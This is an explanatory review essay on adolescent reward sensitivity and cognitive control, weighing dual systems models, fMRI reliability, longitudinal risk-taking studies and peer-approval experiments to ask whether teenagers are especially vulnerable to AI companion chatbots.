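Teenagers and adults can appear to differ in their response to reward when they differ only in their response to the comparison condition. Suppose that winning produces a signal of 5 in both groups, but losing produces a signal of 1 in teenagers and 3 in adults. Subtracting losing from winning gives 4 for teenagers and 2 for adults, so teenagers could appear twice as sensitive to reward. The Dutch researchers subtracted losing from winning, whereas Bjork and colleagues compared the prospect of money with the prospect of none.

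Studies also compare adolescents with adults of different ages. If the response peaks in the late teens, 15-year-olds could show a weaker response than 20-year-olds but a stronger one than their own parents. Recent reviews do not always settle the timing. *Prefrontal cortex development and its implications in mental illness*, published in 2025, gives both 15 to 19 and 18 to 23 as the ages when reward sensitivity and motivation peak.

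Prinstein's argument concerns approval, not money, but the 2024 comparison of girls and their parents gives little reason to think this difference explains the conflict, because the striatum responded similarly to money and approval. On balance, the scans support a modest adolescent peak in the response to winning or losing in games of chance, but not a general rule that adolescents respond more strongly to every kind of reward.

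### When cognitive control levels off

The evidence that control improves during adolescence is stronger. *A canonical trajectory of executive function maturation from adolescence to adulthood* (Tervo-Clemmens, Calabro and colleagues, 2023) combined four American datasets covering 10,766 people aged 8 to 35. Participants performed 17 tasks that required them to hold back a response, keep information in mind, switch between rules or plan ahead. In one, they had to look away from a target despite the natural impulse to look at it.

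Many earlier studies fitted a straight line or a simple curve chosen in advance. Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues let the data determine the shape of the curve, then calculated its slope at every tenth of a year to find when performance stopped changing. Accuracy and speed improved quickly from ages 10 to 15, more slowly from 15 to 18, and levelled off between 18 and 20. Accuracy rose by about 0.14 standard deviations a year between 10 and 15, but only 0.02 a year between 18 and 20. On average, more than 95 per cent of the measurable improvement in accuracy, and nearly all of the improvement in speed, came before age 18.

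These datasets are good evidence that 14-year-olds have weaker control than adults and that 19-year-olds mostly do not, at least on tasks of this kind. They are less informative about small changes after 20, because the largest dataset, which supplied 9,151 of the participants, included no one older than 22, and the two datasets that included people in their late 20s or beyond supplied only 784.

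Psychologists often explain the conflict with later estimates by distinguishing calm from emotional situations. Steinberg and colleagues write that self-control may reach adult levels at around 15 in calm conditions but not until closer to the mid-20s when a task is demanding or emotionally arousing. Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues used only emotionally neutral tasks. The plateau they found at 18 to 20 may therefore not apply to teenagers who are upset, excited or infatuated, as they usually are in the AI companion conversations that worry psychologists.

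Emotion cannot explain why the two studies give different ages, however, because the puzzles and Stroop task in the eleven-country study were also emotionally neutral. The choice of measures explains the difference better. In the table above, Stroop accuracy has reached its maximum by 18–21, which agrees with Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues. The later plateau comes from self-reported planning and, to a lesser extent, the pause before the first move. A longer pause might reflect restraint, but it could also reflect caution or a different strategy.

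Self-reports can even show self-control falling during adolescence. In the study that found a peak in sensation seeking at 15, average self-regulation scores fell from 6.05 at age 11 to 5.26 at 15, then recovered only to 5.61 at 20. Few people would conclude that 11-year-olds have more self-control than 20-year-olds. Perhaps children judge themselves by easier standards, or have fewer temptations to resist.

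Averages also hide differences in how adolescents develop. Hunter and colleagues describe a study by Khurana and others that followed adolescents from age 11 to 18. Impulsivity stayed largely stable in most of them. It peaked, at about 14, only in a group that had started with weak cognitive control. If that pattern is general, "weak brakes" describes some teenagers much better than others.

The abilities that make up control may reorganize as well as improve. *Developmental Changes in the Structure of Executive Function*, a 2025 study of Chinese adolescents aged 10 to 18, found three distinct components from about age 11 to 15: holding back responses, switching between tasks and updating information in memory. After that, the first two merged. A test of holding back responses may therefore not measure quite the same ability at 13 as at 17. By contrast, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues found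 that a general ability accounted for about three-quarters of the age-related change on a typical task.

### The claim that the brain matures at 25

Popular accounts often replace these gradual changes with a fixed age, saying that the brain is not fully developed until 25. Prinstein said "mid-20s". The figure does not appear to come from any single experiment. Several lines of research point to roughly that age, but they concern different things.

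Bjork and colleagues noted in 2010 that structural brain scans had found grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the brain's nerve-cell bodies, still maturing in the frontal cortex into the mid-20s. Changes in the structure of this tissue do not show how well a person can resist an impulse, and people can perform at an adult level while it is still changing.

Some behavioural evidence also supports a later date. In the eleven-country study, self-regulation levelled off between 23 and 26 on average, but it was still rising at 30 in Sweden and Cyprus and had no clear relation to age in India or Jordan. Some broader theories of development put cognitive maturity at 25 or later. Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues cite these theories but conclude that their results do not support a date after 20.

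*Adolescent Brain Development and Progressive Legal Responsibility in the Latin American Context* describes a "maturity gap", in which logical reasoning and memory reach adult levels by about 16 while self-control and concern for the future continue to develop into the 20s. Part of the evidence comes from a sample of 5,404 people in eleven countries, the same number that Steinberg and colleagues recruited before exclusions. This is probably the same sample, in which case the two findings are not independent.

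Any precise age of maturity also depends on what counts as the end of development. A curve that flattens gradually has no natural end point, and a larger study can detect smaller changes and so report a later age. Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues found few individual measures still changing after 18, but when they pooled all the measures, they detected slight gains in accuracy until 20. It is reasonable to say that some aspects of the brain and of self-control continue to develop into the 20s, but misleading to treat 25 as the age at which people become able to control themselves.

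### Why a sound average can hide unreliable individual scores

An age curve describes groups, but to show that reward sensitivity makes some teenagers more vulnerable to chatbots, researchers also have to measure it accurately in individuals. They can check this with test-retest reliability, which is how consistently a measure ranks the same people on two occasions. By a common convention, values below 0.4 are poor and values of 0.75 or more are excellent.

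Measures of brain responses during tasks do badly by this standard. *Test–retest reliability of approach‐avoidance conflict decision‐making during functional magnetic resonance imaging* cites Elliott and colleagues' 2020 meta-analysis, which found an average reliability of 0.397 across 90 studies. *Reliability of the fMRI-based assessment of self-evaluation* reports that the type of task, its length and the time between scans made no significant difference. An earlier review had found an average of 0.50, with individual studies ranging from 0.16 to 0.88. *Neural responses to children's faces* cites a review of 12 longitudinal studies of children and adolescents, in which reliability ranged from poor to excellent depending on the task and brain region.

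In the Dutch scans, for example, the reliability of the nucleus accumbens response over two years was 0.33 on the left side of the brain and 0.22 on the right. Some of that instability may reflect real change, since the participants were growing up. But their scores on the balloon game were more stable over the same period, at 0.56.

Subtraction is one cause of low reliability, as it is for the gap between reward and control. If the signals for winning and losing each have a reliability of 0.8 and correlate at 0.7, the difference between them has a reliability of only (0.8 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.7), or 0.33. Tasks that produce a strong average effect can lower reliability further, because if almost everyone responds more to winning than to losing by a similar amount, there is little stable variation by which to rank people. *Investigating the neural substrates of Antagonistic Externalizing and social-cognitive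 Theory of Mind* also distinguishes a robust effect within people from reliable differences between them.

Unreliable measures make real relationships look weaker. The standard formula is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

Suppose the true correlation between striatal response and harm from a chatbot is 0.30. If the scan has a reliability of 0.40 and the measure of harm has a reliability of 0.80, the expected observed correlation is 0.30 × √(0.40 × 0.80), or about 0.17.

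This greatly increases the number of people a study needs. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a relationship that exists. With the usual threshold for statistical significance, the sample size is approximately:

n = (2.80 / z)² + 3, where z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

Here r is the correlation researchers expect to observe. If r is 0.30, n is about 85, and if r is 0.17, n is about 270. The table repeats the calculation for other reliabilities, keeping the true correlation at 0.30 and the reliability of the harm measure at 0.80 in every row but the first.

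| Measure of reward sensitivity | Reliability | Expected correlation | People needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both measures perfect | 1.00 | 0.30 | 85 |
| Sensation-seeking questionnaire (Meeus and colleagues) | 0.68 | 0.22 | 160 |
| Typical task scan | 0.40 | 0.17 | 270 |
| Left nucleus accumbens, Dutch scans | 0.33 | 0.15 | 330 |
| Right nucleus accumbens, Dutch scans | 0.22 | 0.13 | 490 |

A study that scanned 85 teenagers and found no link between their striatal response and harm from an AI companion would therefore be weak evidence that no link exists. A larger sample would make the weakened correlation easier to detect, but only a more reliable measure or a correction for unreliability could bring it back to 0.30.

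Random errors distort group averages less than individual scores, because readings that are too high and too low tend to cancel out. Suppose the true response is, on average, half a standard deviation higher in teenagers than in adults. With perfect measurement, researchers would need about 63 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With a reliability of 0.40 they would need about 157, but the expected difference in the raw signal would stay the same. The Dutch researchers could therefore find a credible average peak with a measure that ranked individuals poorly.

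Averaging removes only random error. If teenagers slept worse, moved more in the scanner or found the task duller than adults did, the average could be wrong no matter how many people took part. Bjork and colleagues found no age difference in head movement, but they could not rule out a difference in attention.

Questionnaires need smaller samples and cost much less than brain scans, so they might be a better way for researchers to identify vulnerable teenagers. But the questionnaires with good evidence of an adolescent peak are about thrills and danger, so a shy 14-year-old who longs for someone to talk to could get a low score.

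## Whether the imbalance predicts risky behaviour

Even if reward sensitivity peaks in the mid-teens while cognitive control is still improving, the gap between them might be a poor predictor of which teenagers drink, steal or take drugs. Meeus and colleagues ran the strongest direct test of this link, on 7,558 Americans interviewed every two years between the ages of 12 and 25.

To measure sensation seeking, the study asked participants how far they agreed that they enjoyed taking risks, that they liked exciting experiences even if these were a little frightening, and that a life without danger would be dull. To measure impulse control, it asked how far they agreed that they often got "into a jam" by acting without thinking, that planning spoils the fun, and that they needed a lot of self-control to stay out of trouble. Agreement with these last three statements counted as a lack of impulse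 control. Meeus and colleagues then used a statistical method to group people whose scores changed in similar ways over time.

The table shows the gap (sensation seeking minus impulse control) in each of the three groups they found, calculated from their published growth curves. Both scales run from 1 to 4.

| Group | Share of sample | Age 12–13 | Age 16–17 | Age 24–25 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
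| Sensation seeking stronger throughout | 31% | +0.8 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| Control stronger throughout | 32% | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| Level at first, control stronger later | 37% | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.4 |

Steinberg's and Casey's models predict that sensation seeking is highest relative to impulse control in the mid-teens. In all three groups it was relatively highest at 12–13, and impulse control increased relative to it from then on. This comparison makes the questionable assumption that a 3 on one scale equals a 3 on the other, but rescaling would not make the first two groups fit the prediction. Their sensation seeking was flat or falling between 12 and 17 while their impulse control rose, so the balance would shift towards control however the points were weighted. Sensation seeking may still have surged before age 12, when the data begin.

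The data also have many gaps, despite the large sample. A quarter of the participants answered the questions only once, and only about a tenth answered in five or more of the seven rounds. The curves from age 12 to 25 therefore mostly combine data from different people, each followed for only part of that period.

The results for drugs and alcohol fit both models better. The group in which sensation seeking stayed stronger than control smoked, drank and used marijuana the most, even after Meeus and colleagues allowed for sex, ethnicity and family background. Its marijuana use initially grew nearly three times as fast as the other groups' did. Alcohol fit less well, because drinking increased fastest in the group that ended with the strongest control. By age 24–25, the published curves show these two groups drinking about the same amount.

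The wording of the questions limits how much this can prove. People who say they enjoy taking risks are partly reporting the behaviour the researchers want to predict, and people whose drinking causes trouble have good reason to say they often get into a jam. Three such statements can separate people who like danger from those who avoid it, but they cannot show that a distinct reward system is at work. Meeus and colleagues themselves call the statements proxies for brain processes.

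### Other long-term studies

Meisel and colleagues found no link when they used tasks instead of questionnaires. They followed 387 adolescents in western New York. They measured control by how well participants could stop a response they were about to make, and reward sensitivity by how much faster participants reacted when they could win something. They recorded the gap between the two each year from age 12 to 14 and asked about alcohol and marijuana use until age 20. Over that time, the share who had drunk alcohol in the past year rose from 7 to 76 per cent.

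Neither the size of the gap at 12 nor its change over the next two years was related to the use of either drug. Meisel and colleagues also identified 39 adolescents whose gap was unusually wide at 12 and 13, but their drug use did not differ significantly from everyone else's. The study could have detected a small to medium relationship but might have missed a weaker one. It also stopped measuring the gap at 14, shortly before the peak in Steinberg's model.

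Earlier analyses of the same adolescents, using the same tasks, had seemed to give the models more support. Adolescents whose reward sensitivity grew faster also increased their substance use faster, and high reward sensitivity predicted rule-breaking when control was weak. Meisel and colleagues tentatively conclude that researchers can mistake findings like these for evidence about the gap. Their conclusion depends on defining the gap as the difference between reward sensitivity and control. If Steinberg meant that weak control matters more when reward is strongly attractive, the rule-breaking result supports him.

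A Dutch study supports the same conclusion. Peeters, Oldehinkel and Vollebergh (2017), in *Behavioral Control and Reward Sensitivity in Adolescents’ Risk Taking Behavior*, followed 715 adolescents, two-thirds of whom had a raised risk of mental health problems. Self-reported effortful control at age 11, the ability to direct one's own attention and behaviour, was the best predictor of their later alcohol and cannabis use. Meisel and colleagues describe what appears to be the same analysis, in which sensation seeking at 16 was associated with drinking and cannabis use only among those who had reported weak control at 11. The combination of sensation seeking and weak control therefore seems to matter, but the weak control was already there before the mid-teens, when the gap between reward sensitivity and control is supposed to open.

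Researchers have also used the eleven-country sample to test whether reward seeking and self-regulation predict risk-taking. Both did, as the dual systems model predicts, but the two associations were largely independent and neither was unique to adolescence. If thrill-seeking 28-year-olds are also more likely to take risks, the association alone is not evidence about a particular stage of development.

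The closest match to the models comes from Zurich. *An Evaluation of Dual Systems Theories of Adolescent Delinquency*, the study that found a peak in sensation seeking at 15, also asked 1,522 young people which of seven offences they had committed in the past year. The list ran from fare dodging and shoplifting to vehicle theft and assault. Again the researchers sorted participants by the paths their scores followed:

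- In 7.4 per cent, sensation seeking was well above what self-regulation could balance, and delinquency peaked in mid-adolescence at about three kinds of offence.
- In 38.7 per cent, sensation seeking rose and self-regulation dipped in mid-adolescence, but delinquency stayed at about one kind of offence.
- In 53.7 per cent, self-regulation was consistently high, sensation seeking was low, and most years brought no offence or one.

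The models don't easily account for the middle group, whose members went through the predicted change without much of the predicted behaviour. The smallest group supports the models less than it appears to, because the researchers used delinquency itself to help form the groups, which built in some overlap between a wide gap and frequent offending. The pattern also appeared only in boys. Among girls, the group with the widest gap went from about one kind of offence at 11 to two at 20, with no peak in between. The Zurich researchers conclude that the dual systems model describes a small group of high-risk males better than it describes normal development.

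### Gambling in the laboratory

Teenagers have more chances than children to drive, drink and have sex, so surveys of real behaviour cannot easily separate a preference for risk from the opportunity to take risks. Laboratory experiments give everyone the same choices. *The Puzzle of Adolescent Risk Taking* (Defoe, 2016) reprints a 2015 meta-analysis by Defoe and three colleagues, which pooled experiments comparing adolescents with children or adults.

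The experiments used various gambles. In a simple one, a participant chooses between $2 for certain and a coin toss that pays $4 or nothing. Both options are worth $2 on average, but the toss is riskier because its outcomes vary more. Taking more risk in this sense is not necessarily reckless. Most people are too cautious to maximize their winnings, so in some tasks a player who takes more risks earns more money.

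| Comparison | Difference in risk-taking (standard deviations) |
|---|---:|
| Adolescents minus adults | 0.37 |
| Adolescents minus children | 0.00 |
| Early adolescents minus children | 0.04 |
| Early adolescents minus older adolescents | 0.15 |

Adolescents took more risks than adults, as the models predict, but the difference was modest. If one adolescent and one adult were picked at random, the adolescent would be the bigger risk-taker about 60 per cent of the time. The difference also appeared in exciting tasks with immediate feedback on wins and losses, where Steinberg and Casey would most expect it.

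The comparison with children supports the models much less. Casey and her colleagues proposed heightened reward sensitivity because weak control alone could not explain why teenagers are more reckless than children. In the pooled experiments, teenagers were no more reckless than children, so there was no increase to explain. The two changes may cancel out in the laboratory, with teenagers more attracted to the prize but better able to resist it, but that would mean better control can fully make up for the stronger attraction.

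When a task included a safe option, adolescents took fewer risks than children did. In real life, adolescents take more. *Heightened adolescent risk-taking*, a review that builds on the meta-analysis, attributes this contrast to differences in exposure to risk. Children rarely have access to cars or alcohol, so they look cautious in statistics on behaviour such as drunk driving because they have little opportunity to do it.

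Rewards can make teenagers more careful. *Risk, Cognitive Control, and Adolescence* compared 90 adolescents aged 13 to 16 with 96 adults aged 18 to 35, and found that rewards led the adolescents to make more conservative choices in one of its risk tasks. In tests of cognitive control, rewards changed how quickly participants responded but not how efficiently they exercised control. The effect on choices appeared in only one task, so it is weak evidence about teenagers in general, but it counts against the idea that a reward always pushes them towards the riskier option.

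### Risks that peak after adolescence

Other risky behaviours besides binge drinking also peak later than the models suggest. The Zurich researchers, drawing on *Examining the link between adolescent brain development and risk taking* (Willoughby, Good and colleagues, 2013), list deaths from drink-driving, other substance use, sexually transmitted infections and unintentional injuries, all of which tend to peak around the transition to adulthood or soon after it. The main exception is delinquency, which peaks in adolescence.

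Shulman and colleagues defend the models by arguing that 21-year-olds simply have more opportunity to take risks, which can explain this pattern. Stealing from a shop requires no licence or proof of age, so delinquency could peak when the inclination is strongest, while drinking and risky driving could peak later because age limits restrict access to alcohol and cars. This is the best argument that the late peaks are compatible with the models.

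The same argument weakens the case for the models at younger ages. If opportunity can move a peak from 15 to 21, it can also produce much of the rise in risky behaviour between 10 and 15, when children start going out without their parents and making older friends. Children take as much risk as adolescents in the laboratory, which makes this more plausible. To show that a change in the brain also contributes, researchers would need to compare children and teenagers who have similar freedom, which surveys rarely measure well.

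### Pfeifer and Allen's critique

The psychologists Pfeifer and Allen published a critique of the dual systems model in 2012. Strang and colleagues, including Steinberg, replied a year later and grouped the critique's objections into three categories.

**Few studies connect the brain systems to real-world behaviour.** Strang and colleagues agree, but they say it is unreasonable to demand this evidence because brain-imaging studies are too small to provide it. They point out that even when a correlation is as strong as 0.5, a study needs 60 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at a strict statistical threshold. Most developmental studies had fewer than 40 in each age group. They argue that a lack of testing does not show that the imbalance model is inaccurate.

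They are right about the statistics, though the correlation in their example is generous. Because brain scans are so unreliable, 0.17 may be more realistic, and detecting it at the same threshold would take about 580 people. This explains why the evidence is missing, but it can't justify confidence in the model, let alone a confident statement to lawmakers about what teenagers' brains make them do.

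Strang and colleagues also argue that it is "more than coincidental" that reward-seeking behaviour and the brain systems thought to produce it develop on similar timetables. The similarity is a reason to investigate a causal link, but it doesn't establish one, because many things change together between the ages of 10 and 20. For example, height and vocabulary both increase over those years without either causing the other.

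**Activity in the reward system is sometimes associated with good outcomes, and activity in the control system with bad ones.** Pfeifer and Allen took this as evidence against the model. Strang and colleagues have the stronger argument, since the model does not assume that reward-seeking is harmful or that control is always helpful. They note that older adolescents' improved ability to imagine the future helps them plan but also lets them brood, sometimes to the point of depression. Because the model does not assume that reward-seeking is harmful, it cannot by itself show that a chatbot's attention is harmful.

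**Brain development is more complicated than the model allows, and some findings contradict it.** Strang and colleagues answer that every theory of human development faces some inconsistent findings. They propose three sensible tests: whether a refinement can explain the exceptions, whether the theory predicts what its critics say it does, and whether there are now too many exceptions. On reward sensitivity, they list ten studies in which adolescents responded more strongly than children or adults, and suggest that the few exceptions, including those by Bjork's team, measured a different stage of the response.

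That defence was stronger in 2013 than it is now. The comparison of girls and their parents found no difference, and a count based on small early studies with striking results is unreliable. As with prefrontal activity, researchers would also have to decide before seeing the scans which stage of the response matters.

Strang and colleagues criticize Pfeifer and Allen for offering no theory of their own, and say the model remains useful until someone offers one. The model has prompted a lot of research. But a theory can be wrong even if no one has a replacement for it, and researchers have since developed alternatives.

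### Rival explanations

The psychologist Daniel Romer and colleagues proposed the life-span wisdom model, which explains the rise in sensation seeking differently. In this model, all adolescents become keener on new experiences because exploring is how they learn, but only a minority, whose control was already weak in childhood, run into trouble. *Beyond stereotypes of adolescent risk taking* distinguishes sensation seeking and impulsive action, which peak in adolescence, from other forms of risk-taking that decline steadily.

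The model's supporters also measure the imbalance differently. They look for acting without thinking, which they regard as the sign that reward has overridden control, rather than comparing two scores. Meisel and colleagues describe a study in which adolescents who acted this way more and more as they got older went on to have more severe substance use disorders than those who stayed at a low level.

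Most of the evidence for Romer's model was also used to develop it, so the model needed testing on new data. The Zurich study does this, with encouraging results. Sensation seeking rose in every group, but only the small group with the weakest self-regulation had a marked peak in delinquency, and its members already differed from the others at 11. The American survey fits less well, because only one of its three groups showed an adolescent rise in sensation seeking. The model is also hard to refute, because it does not predict how large the vulnerable minority should be and is compatible with both 7 and 31 per cent.

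Fuzzy-trace theory, developed by Valerie Reyna and colleagues, attributes risk-taking to how people reason. Younger people tend to weigh exact risks and benefits, whereas older people rely more on the gist, or basic meaning, of a situation. Defoe uses unprotected sex as an example. The chance of catching HIV on a single occasion is very small and the pleasure is nearly certain, so a careful calculation can favour taking the risk. An adult who relies on gist might instead think "no pleasure is worth any chance of HIV" without calculating the odds.

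Fuzzy-trace theory predicts that, other things being equal, risk-taking falls steadily from childhood to adulthood. The meta-analysis found this decline when a safe option was available. Overall, though, adolescents took as many risks as children, which neither fuzzy-trace theory nor the imbalance models predicted. Applied to AI companions, fuzzy-trace theory suggests a danger that has little to do with craving. A teenager might correctly judge each evening that one more conversation is almost harmless, but the small harms could add up over a year.

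Willoughby and colleagues add that risk-taking is sometimes planned. A 16-year-old who arranges a lift, a fake ID and a story for her parents before going out to drink is using her cognitive control well. In such cases, better control would make the risky behaviour easier to carry out. In the American survey, drinking grew fastest in the group with the strongest control, which is consistent with this, although drinking at 21 is also legal and ordinary. A teenager who hides a companion app from her parents, or gets round its age check, may likewise be planning ahead.

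These accounts may be compatible, since some teenagers may take risks on impulse, others may misjudge the risks, and others may plan to take them. The imbalance models are most persuasive for teenagers who act on impulse, and the studies that followed people over time suggest that these teenagers are a minority.

### From the average teenager to a particular one

Even a real average trend can be of very little use for predicting an individual's score. In Zurich, average sensation seeking rose by 0.71 points between 11 and 15, but children's scores typically differed from the average for their age by about 1.5 points. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen 15-year-old would outscore a randomly chosen 11-year-old about 63 per cent of the time, and would outscore a randomly chosen 20-year-old about 58 per cent of the time. Both figures would be 50 per cent if age made no difference.

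Differences between people of the same age were much larger. At 11, the group that went on to offend most scored 2.4 points higher on sensation seeking than the group that offended least, more than three times the average rise over the next four years. Comparing teenagers with their classmates on sensation seeking would therefore be more useful for finding those at risk than knowing whether they have reached 15.

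Even those comparisons are uncertain in early adolescence. In the American survey, sensation seeking at 12–13 correlated at only 0.49 with the same people's scores two years later, so many of them changed rank relative to their peers. By the early 20s, the correlation between rounds had risen to 0.87. Some of the early change may be real development and some may be measurement error, but in either case anyone relying on a single questionnaire at 12 would misjudge many children.

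A link between traits and drug use also doesn't show what caused the link. Suppose Cara's gap is 3 points at every age from 10 to 30, while Dan's grows from 0 at 10 to 2 at 15 and returns to 0 by 25. Researchers who survey them at 15 find that Cara has the wider gap and uses more drugs. They might blame adolescent brain development, even though Cara will have the same gap at 30 and only Dan's comes from his stage of life.

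Many of the people in these studies look more like Cara. Meeus and colleagues found that in most participants, either sensation seeking or control was stronger throughout. They also cite Bjork and Pardini's earlier suggestion that the high-risk teenagers in such research have a lasting behaviour disorder rather than going through a phase. Such a stable difference might come from genes, a chaotic home or a dangerous neighbourhood, any of which could also lead directly to drug use. Causation may also run the other way, because friends who take drugs could teach a teenager to enjoy risks.

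The best evidence for a developmental cause would be a person's risk-taking rising as their own gap widens and falling as it closes, while their opportunities stay much the same. In the American survey, the most thrill-seeking group had its widest gap at 12–13, when its members hardly smoked or used marijuana. The gap closed by more than three-quarters over the next decade, but Meeus and colleagues found no sign that this slowed the growth in the group's drug use.

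## Whether a chatbot's attention works as social reward

Prinstein's argument about chatbots extends earlier research on how teenagers behave when friends are watching and how they respond to "likes". A friend who watches knows the teenager and will remember what happened. A like appears only as a number on a screen, but it comes from people whose opinion may matter at school. Praise from a chatbot comes from software, usually in private. The argument works only if this praise is rewarding for the same reasons that friends' attention is.

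### Friends in the next room

*Peers Increase Adolescent Risk Taking by Enhancing Activity in the Brain's Reward Circuitry* (Chein, Albert and colleagues, 2011) describes brain scans of 14 adolescents aged 14 to 18, 14 young adults aged 19 to 22 and 12 adults aged 24 to 29, taken while they played a driving game. At each of 20 intersections, a traffic light turned yellow. Players could brake and lose a little time, or keep going and risk a crash, which would delay them longer. Players earned more money for finishing faster.

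Each participant brought two friends of the same age and sex, who watched half of the rounds on a monitor in the scanner's control room. Between rounds, the friends spoke to the participant over an intercom and mentioned that they had predicted how the participant would do, but the researchers had told them to avoid comments that might sway the participant.

When friends were watching, the adolescents' ventral striatum responded more strongly as they decided whether to brake. The older groups showed no such increase, and the age difference was statistically significant. Brain regions involved in cognitive control responded less in adolescents than in adults, whether or not friends were watching. Chein and colleagues concluded that the presence of friends makes the rewards of a risky choice more attractive to teenagers but does not weaken their self-control.

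The players' behaviour supports this less firmly. Adolescents ran more lights and crashed more often when friends were watching, and the older groups did not. But a significant change in one group and not in another does not show that the groups differ, and the direct test of whether being watched by friends affected the age groups differently fell short of significance (p = 0.084). With so few people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of more than one standard deviation between adolescents and adults. Steinberg's earlier experiment with Gardner, *Peer influence on risk taking, risk preference, and risky decision making* (2005), had 306 participants and is still the better evidence about behaviour.

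*Age Differences in the Impact of Peers* (Smith, Steinberg and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment that used a task without risk. Twenty adolescents aged 14 to 19 and 20 adults aged 24 to 32 guessed whether the number on a hidden card was higher or lower than 5. They believed that correct guesses would earn them a bonus, but the researchers had fixed the outcomes in advance. The adolescents' nucleus accumbens responded more strongly to a win than the adults' did when friends were watching, but the two groups did not differ when participants played alone.

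This result is also weaker than it first appears. The difference in how friends' presence affected the two age groups fell just short of the usual 0.05 significance threshold on both sides of the brain (p = 0.052 and 0.055), and a search of the whole brain found no such difference. The adolescents' responses did not change significantly when friends were watching. Part of the age gap came from the adults, whose responses tended to fall.

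Smith and colleagues suggest that they had too few participants to confirm fairly large increases in the adolescents (0.73 and 0.83 standard deviations). Those figures appear to come from a formula for comparing two separate groups, but the same adolescents played both alone and with friends watching. For that design, it makes more sense to divide the average change by the spread of individual changes, which gives about 0.35 and 0.41.

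Later attempts to repeat the effect had mixed results. *Adolescent Brain Development and Progressive Legal Responsibility in the Latin American Context* describes scans of 28 teenagers in which the striatum was active when they made risky decisions in front of peers. Defoe, Dubas and colleagues (2019), in *Is the Peer Presence Effect … only Present in Males?*, had 327 Dutch adolescents aged 12 to 16 play a version of the driving game, either alone or in groups of three classmates. Overall, playing in a group made no difference to risk-taking. Boys and girls took similar risks alone, but boys took more than girls in groups. Many groups ran out of time, and only 79 of the 120 teenagers assigned to groups finished the game.

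The best estimate comes from a meta-analysis, *Effects of peer observation on risky decision-making in adolescence* (2022), which combined 186 results from 53 reports and more than 5,000 participants. On average, observation by peers increased adolescents' risk-taking by 0.16 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen teenager watched by peers has about a 55 per cent chance of taking more risks than a randomly chosen teenager who isn't. By comparison, having peers present doubled risk-taking in the youngest group in Steinberg and Gardner's experiment.

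The average also combines experiments with different results, since the effect was significant only when the peers expressed a liking for risk. If that finding is right, teenagers respond much more to what their friends seem to want than to being watched by them. A chatbot that endorses a dangerous plan may therefore matter more than one that simply keeps a teenager company, although such endorsement could harm an adult too.

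An audience can be a threat as well as a reward. Willoughby, Heffer and colleagues (2021), in *An ERP investigation of children and adolescents' sensitivity to wins and losses*, recorded scalp electrical activity in 443 people aged 8 to 16 while they played a balloon game. Those aged 11 to 16 responded more strongly to losses when a peer was watching. This fits Somerville's review, in which the clearest differences between adolescents and adults concerned rejection and embarrassment. A teenager who values a friend's approval also risks losing it, but that risk is much smaller with a chatbot designed to be agreeable.

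### From friends to likes

Likes are closer to a chatbot's attention because they also reach the teenager through a screen. Sherman and colleagues asked participants to submit photographs from their own Instagram accounts and told them that about 50 other teenagers had already viewed the collection. In the scanner, each participant saw 148 photographs, including 40 of their own. The researchers had made up the number of likes under each one, giving popular photographs 23 to 45 likes and unpopular ones 22 or fewer.

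When participants saw their own photographs, the nucleus accumbens responded more strongly on both sides of the brain to those with many likes than to those with few. For other people's everyday photographs, the difference appeared only on the left, and for photographs of drinking, smoking and other risky behaviour it did not appear. Participants were also more likely to like photographs that already seemed popular. The experiment is reasonable evidence that teenagers find likes rewarding, particularly likes for something of their own.

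The experiment had no adults for comparison, but Sherman and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which adults changed their opinions to match those of peers or experts, and the nucleus accumbens responded more strongly when their opinions agreed. In the 2018 follow-up, the response rose with age among high-school students but not among college students. It may rise during the teenage years and then level off, but the oldest participants were only 21. The comparison of girls with their parents, which found no generational difference in the striatum's response to social reward, is better evidence on whether teenagers find approval more rewarding than adults do.

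Other researchers have asked whether the brain's response to approval can predict problems with social media. In *Developmental changes in brain function linked with addiction-like social media use*, Flannery, Burnell, Prinstein and colleagues (2024) scanned 103 American adolescents up to three times between sixth and ninth grade, when they were about 12 to 15. During the scans, participants saw a photograph of a smiling teenager if they pressed a button quickly enough, and a blurred face if they were too slow. About two years after the last scan, they answered seven questions about signs of addiction to social media, such as cravings.

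The participants who later reported the most signs of addiction had responded strongly to the smiles before puberty and less and less as puberty progressed. Among the others, responses started lower and rose. If a growing sensitivity to approval drives compulsive use, responses should have risen in the first group. The pattern appeared in four brain regions, none of which was the ventral striatum.

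Flannery and colleagues had predicted a decline, by analogy with drug tolerance. They reasoned that teenagers who are very sensitive to approval might use social media more, become used to it and then need more to get the same effect. They could not test this because they had no record of how much participants used social media during those years.

The finding is fragile. It appeared when the researchers split participants into high and low groups, but an analysis using the full range of scores did not meet their threshold. The split also put half the sample into a group labelled "severe". Saying that social media "sometimes" got in the way of things like sleep, exercise or schoolwork counted as one symptom, and six such answers were enough to put a participant in that group. Many teenagers who give those answers probably don't have anything like an addiction.

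*Navigating the Algorithm*, a review of social media and adolescent mental health, describes a three-year fMRI study in which teenagers who did not check social media habitually became less sensitive to the prospect of social feedback as they matured. Habitual checkers showed a different pattern in several brain regions, including the ventral striatum. A declining response therefore seems to be normal in this study, but it seems to be a warning sign in Flannery's.

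The two findings may be compatible, because the checking study measured anticipation of feedback, while Flannery and colleagues found their pattern in responses to receiving it. But the findings do not support a simple rule that a stronger or growing response to approval leads to heavier use. Nor do they establish whether frequent checking changes how the brain develops or teenagers whose brains develop differently check more often. The review also reports that other studies of screen use found no effect on how the brain's activity is organized.

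### What changes when the source is a machine

The approval in these experiments was often fake. Nobody had liked the photographs in Sherman's study, and the smiling teenagers in Flannery's came from a database of faces. This somewhat supports the idea that a chatbot's praise could work as social reward, since the brain can evidently respond to signs of approval that no real person gave.

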